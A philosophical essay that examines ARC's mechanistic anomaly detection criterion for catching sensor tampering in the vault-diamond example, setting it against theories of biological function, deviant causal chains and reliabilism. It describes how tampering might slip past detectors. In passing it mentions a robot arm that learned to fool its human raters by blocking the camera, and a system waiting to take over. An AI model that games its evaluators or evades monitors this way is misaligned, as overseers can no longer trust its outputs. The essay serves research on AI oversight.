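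Boorse's theory also depends on the choice of unit. Of the roughly 300 million sperm in a healthy man's ejaculate, only one or a few can fertilise an egg. If each sperm counted as a separate part, nearly all would fail at their only function. Boorse therefore treats the whole ejaculate as the unit, and cites a medical handbook that accepts a sample as normal if fewer than 25% of the sperm are dead.

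### Does a large share make a reason normal?

In Boorse's theory, being typical is part of what makes a function normal. Frequency seems to have a different role in ARC's procedure. If the people who prepared the trusted set are right that the bad reasons together have a share of at most ε, a reason with a larger share can't be bad. A reason with a smaller share could be good or bad, so the detector flags it as a precaution. On this reading, a large share is evidence that a reason is good, and "normal" doesn't just mean "common".

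The way people choose ε supports this reading. Boorse's boundary between normal and diseased is partly conventional, so two doctors could draw it in slightly different places without either being mistaken. But people can be mistaken about ε, because setting it too low makes the detector pass tampering, which they built it to catch. That would not be an error if a large share were enough to make a reason normal. ARC also describes flagging a rare but harmless type of object permanence as a false positive, which makes sense only if a reason can be both rare and acceptable.

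Even accurate shares also don't help identify the good reason when bad reasons are common. Suppose someone applied the procedure to the 10,000 training cases, 60% of which involve tampering. An accurate ε would be 0.6, so any set of reasons that covers at least 40% of the cases would be plausibly good. The real diamond is one such set by itself, and tampering is another. Each set excludes the other reason, so the detector flags every new output, whichever of the two reasons is behind it.

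ARC describes its basic method as pointing to "the most common cause" of an effect, which suggests that frequency could also be used to pick out the mechanism in the first place. Suppose a visitor asks what football is, and someone points at a park and says, "It's the game most of those children are playing." If the children all switch to tennis next week, "football" still refers to the game they were playing before. Similarly, developers could use frequency in the trusted set to pick out a mechanism and then keep it as the standard. If tampering later became the usual reason for a diamond to appear on camera, a detector that still used the original π would continue to flag the tampering.

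ARC suggests handling the clever defence by adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. This approach relies less on how often each mechanism operates. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when a clever defence stops a robber, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A robber who takes the diamond has to fake both readings. The detector would look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, which is the fact that the diamond is safe. It could then accept an unfamiliar way of keeping the diamond safe and still flag tampering.

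ARC thought this might work for simple explanations but mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would behave. Frequency would still matter, because a plausibly good explanation would have to cover at least 1 − ε of the cases where both sensors give normal readings. But a clever defence would no longer need to account for a large share of those cases.

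## Is the criterion a selected-effect norm?

Xu often tied the normal reason to training, which strengthens whatever lowers a model's error. Perhaps a mechanism is normal when it does what led training to strengthen it. Biologists seem to judge hearts and kidneys this way, and philosophers have spent fifty years trying to say exactly what that judgment involves.

### What a part is for

Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) started the modern debate. In *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credited it with changing the direction of the whole subject. Wright proposed that the function of a part X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping is a side effect.

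Theories of this kind are called etiological, from the Greek word for "cause", because they define what a part is for by how it came to exist. Wright's formula has trouble with broken parts. A heart that is too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, but it can't be there because it pumps. In a 1976 book, Wright allowed for failure in goal-directed behaviour by requiring only that the behaviour "tends to" bring about its goal. Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) objected that any threshold for how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. Mating displays are for attracting a mate even if most of them fail.

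Millikan's own definition, first set out in a 1984 book, refers to the past instead of present tendencies. Roughly, an item has the "proper function" of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. A child's heart is a copy, by way of the parents' genes, of hearts that pumped, so it has the function of pumping even if it has been defective since birth. Justin Garson, who has developed the theory further, compares having a function to being someone's sibling, which also depends on history. A part's abilities depend on its present condition, so it can have a function that it cannot perform.

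Millikan also allows an item to get its function from whatever produced it. She calls this a derived proper function. One of her examples is a chameleon, which has a mechanism for matching its skin to its background. On a background where no chameleon has ever sat, its skin may turn a colour no chameleon has ever had. The function of this new colour is to match that background, and the colour fails at its function if the mechanism makes a mistake.

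In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander identified a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her full definition, which David Buller quotes, refers to what items of the same type did for an organism's ancestors. A diseased heart can malfunction because earlier hearts helped those ancestors by pumping.

Boorse and others objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replied that this matters only if the theory describes what people have in mind when they talk about functions. She meant her definition to be like "water is H₂O", and people can recognise water without knowing any chemistry. Neander instead defended the theory as an analysis of a concept.

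Paul Sheldon Davies argued that historical theories don't allow for malfunction after all. If a type consists of the items with the property that selection favoured, an item without that property doesn't belong to the type, so it has no function to fail at. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2016) agreed that the theories needed adjusting and proposed two conditions for belonging to a functional type, both of which a part can meet even when it doesn't work.

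### Normal explanations and π

Knowing a part's function isn't enough for MAD, because a part can perform its function in an unusual way. For example, a heart still pumps blood when an implanted pacemaker keeps it beating.

Millikan's concept of a Normal explanation captures this difference. A Normal explanation is the account of how a part performed its function on the past occasions that led to its selection. For the heart, this account includes the signals from its own cells that make the muscle contract. When a device sends the signals instead, the blood still circulates, but the Normal explanation no longer fully explains why.

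"Normal" conditions here are those in which an animal's abilities helped its kind survive, which may not be the average conditions. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one into outer space. The average mouse is now in a vacuum, but this doesn't make a vacuum normal for the remaining mouse. The past successes may also be rare. Unlike Boorse, a historical theorist can say that each sperm has the function of fertilising an egg, because it descends from the few that succeeded.

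ARC's π has the same structure as a selected-effect norm. It explains how a set of past successes came about, and a new case is normal if the same explanation covers it. Neither standard changes if tampering becomes common later.

Millikan and ARC differ mainly in how they decide which cases belong in the collection. Millikan includes a past success if it helped to bring about the part's existence, whether or not anyone approved of it. ARC includes a case if people are confident that the diamond was really there, even if the case had no effect on the model.

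The selected-effect account and ARC's criterion also treat rare successes differently. A mechanism that rarely operates can still have a Normal explanation if selection favoured it for what it did on those few occasions, but ARC's ε procedure flags any reason whose share of the trusted cases is too small.

Derived functions make this difference larger. In the earlier example, an AI system stops a robber with a defence that nobody has tried before. If training selected the system's planning mechanism because it kept diamonds safe, the new plan has the derived function of keeping this diamond safe, much as a chameleon's new colour has the function of matching its background. The defence could therefore satisfy a selected-effect norm, while ARC's basic procedure might flag it. But if training selected the planning mechanism only because it kept a diamond on camera, a new plan for tampering with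 the cameras would have a derived function too.

### What the weights screen off

ARC's reason for setting aside the "teleological explanation", which appeals to training, was that the weights "screen off the training process". The term comes from probability theory. C screens off A from B if, once we know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of B:

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

For example, a child's grandparents affect the child's blood group, but only through the parents. If we already know which versions of the blood-group gene each parent carries, learning about the grandparents doesn't help us predict the child's blood group. For a neural network, the claim is that

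P(output | weights, input and training) = P(output | weights and input)

If two companies trained networks of the same design on different footage and by chance ended up with identical weights, the networks would make identical predictions. Training history might still help people work out how the weights produce a prediction, and ARC later became interested in monitoring training.

Supporters of selected-effect theories can accept all of this. The present state of a heart also screens off its evolution. A cardiologist who knew everything about a patient's heart and circulation couldn't predict the next beat any better by learning about the patient's ancestors. Garson makes a similar point when he separates what a trait is able to do from what its function is. Screening off therefore shows that people can explain an output without mentioning training, but not that training is irrelevant to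 whether the output is normal. ARC gave no separate argument for the second claim.

ARC's verdicts also depend on more than the weights. π explains the model's behaviour on the trusted set, so two teams with the same network but different trusted sets could get different explanations. They might then disagree about whether a new output is normal.

ARC's criterion still involves history, but only the history of how a single output was produced. An etiological norm can also apply to how a mechanism came to exist, though ARC's does not. This is why a perfect replica of the network passes whenever the original would, even though the robber's perfect replica of the diamond fails the check.

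Researchers outside ARC also commonly explain networks without referring to their history. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), describes how researchers divide a network into components and work out what each contributes. In one of his examples, OpenAI researchers studied the part of an image classifier that detects curves and set out to rebuild it from scratch in a new network. Nobody trained the rebuilt weights to detect curves, but they can have the same role in their network as the originals had.

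Philosophers call this kind of role, which is whatever a part contributes to an ability of the whole system, a Cummins function, after Robert Cummins. Millikan accepted the notion as useful but distinguished it from purpose. Clouds have the role of producing rain in the water cycle, but they have no purpose, so a cloud that produces no rain isn't defective.

### Four cases that separate the norms

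**A network assembled by chance.** In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson argued that it can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them. Millikan describes a similar accidental double. On her theory, the double's heart doesn't have the function of circulating blood, and none of its parts can be defective.

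Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained network. On a selected-effect norm, nothing in the accidental network has a function, so its outputs are neither normal nor abnormal. ARC's check would give the accidental network the same verdicts as the trained one, because the same weights and trusted set lead to the same π. An ordinary copy of the trained network, however, would keep the original's functions, because Millikan's definition covers copies. ARC's verdicts would again stay the same.

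*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book about how AI outputs get their meaning, calls it "an arguably bad result" that a creature without the right history has no such functions. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which fools people because it has many of the marks of gold. She adds that nothing so complex has ever come about by chance. That may be a good reply for a theory of what functions are, but the owner of the vault needs to know when the diamond is gone, and the accidental network's predictions are exactly as misleading as the original's.

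Neyman's robot arm blocked the camera's view instead of grasping the ball. Suppose training strengthened this trick because the people watching gave it high scores. On a selected-effect norm, the arm works properly when it fools them and malfunctions when it stops in the wrong place and they see the gap. Now suppose someone inspects the arm by hand and builds a trusted set from the few attempts in which it really held the ball. ARC's check would flag the trick, because the trick plays no part in explaining those successes.

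Selection can favour harmful things in living bodies too. Garson accepts that selection within a person's lifetime could give an antibody the function of attacking healthy tissue, or give the brain's reward system the function of pursuing cocaine. He thinks a part's function doesn't depend on anyone's values, and considers this an advantage of the theory. By contrast, the people who assemble a trusted set choose cases in which they got what they wanted.

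One could try to bring the developers' wishes into the selected-effect norm by appealing to the arm's purpose. They built it to grasp things, and Millikan's theory also covers tools. The arm would then have two conflicting functions, one from the developers' intentions and the other from training. Millikan and Garson both accept that functions can conflict. Fooling the camera fails to fulfill the intended function, so applying this norm would lead to the same conclusion about the trick as ARC's. But the intention concerns only the result. If the arm used the trick and the ball happened to get caught in its fingers, the arm would have achieved what the developers intended, although by an unusual mechanism.

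Suppose a model has two mechanisms for predicting camera footage. One tracks the diamond as an object, and the other repeats the last frame when nothing is moving. Training favoured both because both made accurate predictions. After training, the developers collect a trusted set in a vault where guards are always walking about, so only the first mechanism operates. Later, on a night when nothing is moving, the second mechanism predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

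Under a selected-effect norm, this prediction would be normal, because the mechanism is doing what training favoured it for. The trusted cases wouldn't affect that verdict, because they came too late to affect the model. ARC's check would flag the prediction, because π doesn't include the second mechanism. If the developers added enough quiet nights to the trusted set, the check would accept the prediction, even though the model's weights would be unchanged.

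This gives the developers some control over what counts as normal. They may have good reason to leave out a mechanism that repeats the last frame, since it might keep predicting a diamond after a robber had quickly taken the real one, but they can't change the fact that training favoured it.

Suppose the developers train a model only on street scenes that contain no diamonds, and one of its mechanisms keeps people's faces steady from frame to frame. When the developers use the model in the vault, this mechanism happens to keep the diamond's facets steady as well. Training never favoured the mechanism for this use, but the mechanism is active throughout the trusted set and belongs to π, so ARC's check would accept a new output that depends on it.

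On a selected-effect norm, the mechanism's function is to keep faces steady. Keeping the diamond steady is a lucky side effect, so the mechanism wouldn't malfunction if it blurred diamonds. This assumes that "faces", rather than, say, "solid objects", correctly describes what training favoured, but a selected function can often be described in more than one way. Biologists call a by-product of selection a spandrel, and a trait that has acquired a new use an exaptation. In a later paper, Millikan treated exaptations and useful spandrels as kinds of Cummins functions, not proper functions.

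The selected-effect verdict could change if the developers continued training the model on footage from the vault. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that a language model first trained to predict text can gain new functions when a company trains it further to give answers that people like. It compares such models to Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner before it became a toy. If further training preserved the face mechanism because of its effect on diamonds, keeping diamonds steady would become one of its functions, even if its weights hardly changed. The mechanism would pass ARC's check both before and after the extra training.

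### Does training select anything?

A selected-effect norm can apply to a network only if something in the network's history counts as selection or gives its parts functions in some other way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection. On this view, the function of an arrangement of weights is determined by how it helps to minimise the loss, which measures the network's error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random weights at the start of training to natural variation, and training to a selective force that strengthens useful patterns.

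However, the usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts a single network that has no offspring. For each weight w, it calculates the slope of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if w increased slightly. It then moves w in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × slope

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the loss is (w − 5)², w is currently 2, and η is 0.1. The slope is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6, so the new weight is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6.

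A method that worked more like natural selection could build one network with a weight of 1.9 and another with 2.1. Their losses would be 9.61 and 8.41, so it would keep the second and discard the first. Both methods move the weight towards 5, but gradient descent never builds the network with a weight of 1.9, so it has no losing rival to discard.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that gradient descent is nevertheless a form of cumulative selection, in which many small changes build up. It considers the objection that the changes aren't completely random because the slope determines their direction, but concludes that allowing such biased search does little harm. That may answer the objection about randomness, but gradient descent still has no rivals to select among.

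Wright's and Millikan's definitions also seem to apply differently here. The weight moved to 2.6 because a change in that direction would reduce the loss, which sounds like Wright's "because it does Z". Millikan requires earlier items that actually did Z, and no network with a weight of 2.6 had yet made a prediction. But training takes thousands of steps, and each begins with the network making real predictions. When these are accurate, training changes the weights very little, so a successful mechanism may survive partly because of what it has already done.

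Garson offers a way to count this kind of survival as selection. He thinks the traditional theory is arbitrary in requiring reproduction or copying. Brain cells don't produce offspring, but some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. On his generalized theory, a function is an activity that caused a trait's "differential reproduction" or its "differential retention" (one thing lasting longer than another) in a population.

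Critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet withstanding erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect the others. His critics then imagined rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain, or grind against each other in a tumbler. He now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's prospects by using a common resource. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, but the rocks don't.

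The mechanisms inside a network might meet it too, if the resource is the remaining error. Suppose the correct prediction is 10 and the network predicts 2u + v, where u and v are weights in different mechanisms and both start at 0. Gradient descent changes u twice as fast as v, and u also counts double in the prediction, so the first mechanism's contribution grows four times as fast as the second's. When the prediction reaches 10, the first mechanism contributes 8 and the second 2. The error is then zero, so both stop growing. Without the first mechanism, the second would have grown until it contributed 10.

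Both mechanisms survive in this example, so it shows competition but not differential retention. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the shrinkage is 1% per step, a weight that training never reinforces falls to about 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 steps. Under weight decay, useful mechanisms last because training keeps restoring them. Without it, a mechanism that is never active in training may survive unchanged, like a hard rock, but it has no activity that could explain its survival.

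So training can plausibly meet Garson's requirement for differential retention, at least with weight decay. It is less clear whether the mechanisms are individuals of the same type, because people still disagree about how to divide a network into mechanisms.

Derived functions may make the question less important. Brandon Conley argued against Garson that a connection between brain cells can get its function from the evolved process that preserves useful connections, even if the connection never reproduces. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* also defends Millikan's approach to traits that first appear during an organism's life. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Developers copy gradient descent from project to project because it has produced networks with low loss. The method therefore has the function of producing such networks, and the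 mechanisms it produces can have the derived function of lowering the loss.

The model in the vault example lowers its loss by predicting the camera footage accurately. When it correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, its mechanisms are doing what training favoured them for, whether the diamond is really there or a robber has tampered with the cameras. To count the prediction as normal only when the diamond is there, ARC needs people to say which cases they trust.

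## If the norm is explanatory, what makes a departure from it wrong?

ARC's check doesn't give the same verdicts as a norm based on what is typical or on what training favoured. An explanatory norm comes closer. For the vault, the explanatory reading is:

*A new prediction of a diamond on camera is normal if and only if π, the explanation of the trusted cases, also explains that prediction.*

The new prediction does not have to resemble the old ones, and being correct is not enough to make it normal. The criterion applies only to outputs that look good. If the model predicts footage of an empty vault, the owner can reject the plan without asking why the model predicted it.

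This norm is etiological only for single outputs, because the verdict depends on how the model produced a particular prediction, not on how the mechanism came to exist.

ARC's ε procedure applies the criterion cautiously, so it can flag an output even though π as a whole explains it, as happened with the 199 guards.

Philosophers of action and perception have needed a similar idea for decades. They often want to say that one thing caused another "in the right way", but have found it very hard to say what the right way is.

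### The climber's grip

In Donald Davidson's theory of action, people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires both cause the action and make it reasonable from their point of view. Someone adds sage to a stew intentionally if he wants a tastier stew, believes sage will help, and adds it because of this desire and belief.

Davidson gave a counterexample to this simple version of the theory in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain because the reason caused the behavior it supported, but in the wrong way for the behavior to be intentional.

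In another example, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning, which here would run from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. Davidson was unsure whether this worked for the pig case, and he thought nothing of the kind would work for the climber case. Suppose we add that the climber's belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his hold. That new desire could unnerve him too, so we would still have to say how it must cause the loosening.

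Later attempts have tended to be too strict. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* (2007) discusses a proposal that nothing may come between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process. This would exclude many ordinary intentional actions. Requiring that everything go as planned would also be too strict, because hardly anything does. If a goalkeeper slightly deflects a footballer's shot but it still goes in, the footballer has scored intentionally. Plans also leave out most details. The gunman had no plan concerning pigs, so it is hard to say which part of his plan the stampede departed from.

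Davidson had a more general reason for pessimism. A complete definition would list conditions under which an intentional action always follows. This would amount to a strict law connecting beliefs and desires with behaviour, and he thought there were no such laws. ARC doesn't have this problem, since a network's weights and input determine its calculation exactly. But ARC still has to say which of the possible routes through the calculation is the right one, and exact laws don't determine which. As Keil points out, there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains, and the stampede breaks no natural laws. Similarly, a network that predicts the robber's convincing fake may be calculating without error.

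### Sensitivity and variance

Bill Brewer says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant in the climber's case. Her thoughts made her let go, but it made no difference that they were also a reason for letting go. One way to develop this is to ask what would have happened if she had intended something slightly different.

Christopher Peacocke proposed a test of this sort in 1979 under the name "differential explanation", and John Bishop later developed it. As Keil summarises the strategy, behaviour must depend on the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. A climber in control of the rope who lets out ten centimetres would have let out twenty if she had intended to, whereas the unnerved climber's grip would have failed whatever length she had in mind. *On deviant causal chains: no need for a general criterion*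 (2009), by Torbjörn Tännsjö, considers a similar suggestion from Markus Schlosser, that the loosening isn't responsive to the desire.

ARC's focus on variance resembles this test. The detector identifies what the model's score varies with across D, then checks whether the same things account for the new score. In the earlier example, the score is the sum of a diamond part and a wiring part, and its average is 50. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, so that the diamond part is 12 points below its average and the wiring part is 12 points above its average. The score is still 50, so there is no difference in the total to explain. But if the detector separates the parts, it finds a large contribution from the wiring, which hardly varied in the trusted cases.

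However, Peacocke's test is about what would have happened if one intention had been different, while ARC's is about which mechanisms produce the variation in a whole set of cases.

Sensitivity also isn't enough by itself. Peacocke imagined a patient whose nerves receive artificial stimulation, so that her body moves exactly as she intends. Different intentions would have produced different movements, but Peacocke denied that these movements are her intentional actions. The robber's fake diamond is similar. If the real diamond had been scratched, a careful robber would have copied the scratch. The footage would still depend on what the real diamond looked like, but through the robber's work instead of the mechanism in π.

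Grice (1961) raised another problem in *The Causal Theory of Perception* when he asked what it takes to see an object. The object must help cause the viewer's visual impression, but the sun and the viewer's eyes also help cause it, and the viewer doesn't see them. H. H. Price had suggested distinguishing these causes by how much of the view they affect. Sunlight is a "standing" condition because changing it would alter everything the viewer sees, while the object is a "differential" condition because changing it would alter only part of the view.

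Grice replied with an example in which someone sees several objects on a dark night, each lit by a separate hidden torch. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, so the torch is a differential condition, but the person sees the object and not the torch.

The same problem could arise in the vault. If a lamp flickers throughout the trusted cases, it might explain more of the variation in the footage than the diamond does. The lamp would then be part of π. Analyzing the variation would reveal both influences, but not which one the owner cares about.

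### Pointing to examples

Grice's solution was to point to examples. When someone looks at her hand in good light, the hand makes it look to her as if a hand is in front of her. On his account, seeing an object means having an impression that the object helps cause in that kind of way, "whatever that kind of way may be". The ordinary concept of seeing leaves the mechanism unspecified, and a specialist in vision can fill it in. Other people can often tell that several cases involve the same kind of mechanism without knowing what it is.

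ARC's strategy has the same form, with the trusted cases in place of the hand in good light and the search for π in place of the specialist. People don't have to define an undisturbed diamond in terms of the model's calculations, which may use very unfamiliar concepts, or anticipate every kind of tampering. A detector with the right π would flag even robberies that nobody has thought of, because they work differently from the trusted cases.

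But examples don't determine which of their features matter. Looking at one's hand in good light is an example of seeing by reflected light, but also of seeing something at arm's length and of seeing part of one's own body. Grice accepted that people see objects even through distorting spectacles, so a new case doesn't have to match the examples exactly.

The trusted cases have many features in common too. ARC accepts that with only one sensor, its method can't distinguish between different parts of the causal path. If nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, "nobody tried to steal the diamond", "the diamond was safe" and "light from the diamond reached the camera" were true in all of them. The owner cares about the diamond's safety, but the camera's readings alone don't distinguish it from the other two features.

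Keil has a further objection to "Gricean deference", the strategy of leaving the blank for specialists to fill. Before a neurophysiologist can look for what goes wrong in deviant cases, someone has to decide which cases are deviant, and they can't do that by examining nerves. In the pig example, there may be nothing unusual in the gunman's body, because he aimed and fired in an ordinary way. Even where there is something to find, the deviant cases might have no physical feature in common and form only a long, miscellaneous list.

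ARC asks people to do only half of this sorting, choosing examples of good cases but not of bad ones. This is deliberate, since the dangerous cases may be the ones people can't recognise. But it means π describes how the good cases work, not what makes them better than the others.

### A true prediction from a loop

In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, so his conclusion is true only by luck.

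Grice had described a similar case for perception. A man seems to see a clock on a shelf, and there is one there. But an expert is stimulating the man's brain to produce the impression, which would stay the same if someone took the clock away. Grice thought we should say that the man doesn't see the clock, because it plays no part in causing his impression.

Such a case arises in the vault if someone rigs the cameras to loop an hour of last night's footage but leaves the diamond untouched. The model takes account of the loop and correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. The owner concludes that the diamond is in the vault, and she is right. But π includes light travelling from the diamond to the cameras during the hour in question, and that light did not produce this footage. ARC's criterion therefore counts the prediction as abnormal, and the detector should flag it.

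This looks like a mistake, because the diamond really does stay in the vault. If the loop were part of a plan for guarding the diamond, the owner would be rejecting a plan that works.

But suppose a robber has taken the diamond from another vault with the same loop. The cameras show the same footage, and the model predicts it for the same reason, because the diamond doesn't affect the footage in either vault. A check that considers only why the model predicts this footage can't distinguish the two vaults, so if it passes the harmless loop, it also passes the theft. A detector could distinguish them if it could determine whether the model represents the diamond as present, but that would require solving the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

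So it is reasonable to flag the loop, provided that people understand the flag to mean only that this footage is not evidence that the diamond is there. The diamond may still be there.

The owner could still learn from other evidence that the diamond is safe. If nobody has tampered with the pressure plate, its reading still depends on the diamond's weight, and a separate check of that reading could pass. She would then know that her diamond is safe and that something is wrong with her cameras.

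### Who says that a difference is a fault?

Some of the experiments ARC suggests involve two equally acceptable mechanisms. A language model might write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or as excited. A good detector should flag the excited scream if the character is scared in all the trusted cases, and the scared scream if the character is excited in all of them. Neither scream is a malfunction, so a difference from π is not enough to make an output wrong.

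The people who chose the trusted cases don't supply the missing judgment, because they vouched only for the result, which was that the diamond was really there. They didn't examine the mechanism and approve of it, or condemn all the others. Since they haven't vouched for outputs that π fails to explain, we have a good reason to be cautious about those outputs, but not to call them wrong. A forager who knows only one edible kind of mushroom likewise has a good reason to leave unfamiliar mushrooms alone, even though some of them may be edible.

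The curators can also be wrong. If they include some cases of tampering, their confidence doesn't make the tampering acceptable. Their trust gives people a reason to rely on normal outputs, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with abnormal ones.

The developers' intentions might do better, although developers intend a result, such as a safe diamond, and usually have no particular mechanism in mind. Keil shows how an intention might still exclude some ways of achieving a result. The gunman couldn't have ruled out the pigs beforehand, because he hadn't thought of them, but once he learns what happened, he can sincerely say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." Keil concludes that a causal chain is deviant when it differs from what would have happened if events had matched the intention as the agent specifies it afterwards.

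Keil borrows a test from Christoph Lumer to show that the agent can't just say anything afterwards. The test is whether the agent would have acted in the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would have taken the same shot even if he had known that the goalkeeper would touch the ball, so the deflection doesn't matter.

Developers could apply this test to a model's plans. They would presumably have gone ahead with a clever defence that would stop a robber if they had been told about it in advance, but they would not have gone ahead with a plan that let him replace the diamond with a fake. The test separates the two cases as we would want, even if π explains neither.

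The main objection is that developers have to understand a mechanism before they can say whether they would have accepted it. ARC wants a method that works even when nobody understands the model that well. A flag might still usefully prompt an investigation, but the developers' answer would then decide whether anything was wrong.

Another approach is to argue for a connection between π and safety. In the trusted cases, the footage was good evidence because π linked it to a real diamond. When π doesn't explain the footage, people lose that reason for relying on it. On this view, the "ought" is a rule about evidence: people shouldn't rely on an output when their reason for trusting outputs of that kind no longer applies. This fits the loop well, since the owner's conclusion is true but the footage doesn't support it.

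The argument also needs the diamond to be safe whenever π does apply. Ramana Kumar questioned this in the comments on ARC's post. He contrasted π with the explanation a person would give, which he called ɸ: there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the model predicts accurately. Both explanations hold in the trusted cases. But π describes calculations inside the network, and some of them might resemble the human idea of a persisting object only on familiar inputs. On an unfamiliar input, π might still explain the prediction even if ɸ is false.

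Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, replied that this didn't look possible to him and asked for a concrete example. He was willing to assume that the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange. He also pointed out that the detector could still flag tampering that π as a whole explained, as long as some sub-explanation covered the trusted cases but not the tampering.

Kumar then suggested that the approach was unfalsifiable, because it seemed to him to define "the model knows that the diamond is unsafe" in a way that ruled out the usual explanation. If so, ARC would have made the connection between π and safety true by definition. Christiano disagreed. He said that people could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms that no heuristic argument distinguishes. To avoid the word "know", they could also look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper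 with the sensors when no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal reason. But he accepted that these searches are difficult without a formal definition of a heuristic argument. Until there is one, the claim that π guarantees safety remains a conjecture.

A commenter called Vaniver raised the opposite problem, that people often want an AI system to succeed for an unusual reason. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason if nobody has cured that cancer before. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but should not *remain* healthy for the normal reason. This is consistent with the rule about evidence, which concerns the link between the patient's health and the camera, not between the drug and the patient's health. But someone has to choose which link must stay normal, and the choice depends on what people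 want to learn from the camera.

Finally, the criterion may contain no norm and only compare mechanisms. Christiano described ARC's aim as trying to "formally define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason", without mentioning fault. On this view, a detector is like a thermometer, which shows that a patient's temperature is 39°C. A doctor then decides whether to do anything about it. Keil makes a similar point about medicines. The difference between a drug's main effect and its side effects is that people want one and not the others, and no physical property corresponds to this difference.

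ARC's talk of false positives seems to count against this view. If a detector only reports differences, it makes no error when it flags a clever defence, because the defence does work differently. A defender of the view could reply that the report is accurate and the error lies in how people act on it, since people who reject every flagged plan will sometimes reject good ones.

That reply explains the false positives, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral, because π depends on cases that people chose for having the result they wanted, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on which patients the doctor considers healthy.

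## When do two outputs have the same reason?

After developers choose their trusted cases, they must still decide how finely to describe what happened in them. If π is only the claim that the network multiplied its inputs by its weights and added up the results, it holds for every output, including the prediction of a robber's fake, so the detector would never flag anything. If π instead specifies the exact activation of every neuron, the detector would flag nearly everything, because new inputs almost never reproduce those numbers. A useful description lies somewhere in between. The ε procedure already went wrong here when it counted 199 guards as separate reasons.

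In his interview with Filan, Xu gave examples of when he wanted a new output to count as having the same reason as earlier ones. If an AI system that learned to add uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever seen, its output should count. If an AI journalist covers an unexpected coup by describing what its cameras show, that should count too, but not if it starts making things up. Filan wasn't convinced that any notion of mechanism would give these results. Someone who takes up chess after other board games is reasoning in the same way only under a very general description, and a description that general might also cover a system that has been waiting for its chance to take over.

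Xu's simplest version of the check would list every mechanism that operates in the trusted set and flag any output produced by another mechanism. He estimated that a million trusted cases would give a false alarm rate of around one in a million, as long as new cases come from the same source. This estimate is reasonable if there are only a few mechanisms. But suppose we describe the network so finely that it has a million equally common mechanisms. After a million trusted cases, about 37% of them still won't have appeared, so the detector would flag about 37% of new outputs. The false alarm rate therefore depends on how finely we divide the network into mechanisms as well as on how much data we have.

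### The generality problem

Philosophers know this difficulty from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), part of the theory's appeal is the prospect of explaining justification in terms of something more basic. But reliabilists have to specify which process must be reliable.

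Conee and Feldman (1998) gave the best-known statement of the problem. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is one nearby. A particular series of events in his eyes and brain caused this belief. Reliability is a tendency, so it can belong to an eye or a repeatable type of process, but not to a series of events that happened only once. And any single series belongs to many types.

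PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* uses the example of a person's belief that they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief is an example of seeing, of seeing in favourable conditions, and of seeing in favourable conditions at that exact place and time. According to the PhilArchive version of this summary, the belief is moderately justified if we choose the first type, highly justified if we choose the second, and impeccably justified if we choose the third, which may cover only this one true belief. Conee and Feldman called reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a principled way of choosing between such types.

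Each network output happens only once, so saying that two outputs have the same reason means that they belong to the same type. A type that covers only one place and time resembles a sub-explanation that makes an exception for one particular Tuesday. ARC rules out such exceptions, but this doesn't determine how broad the remaining types should be.

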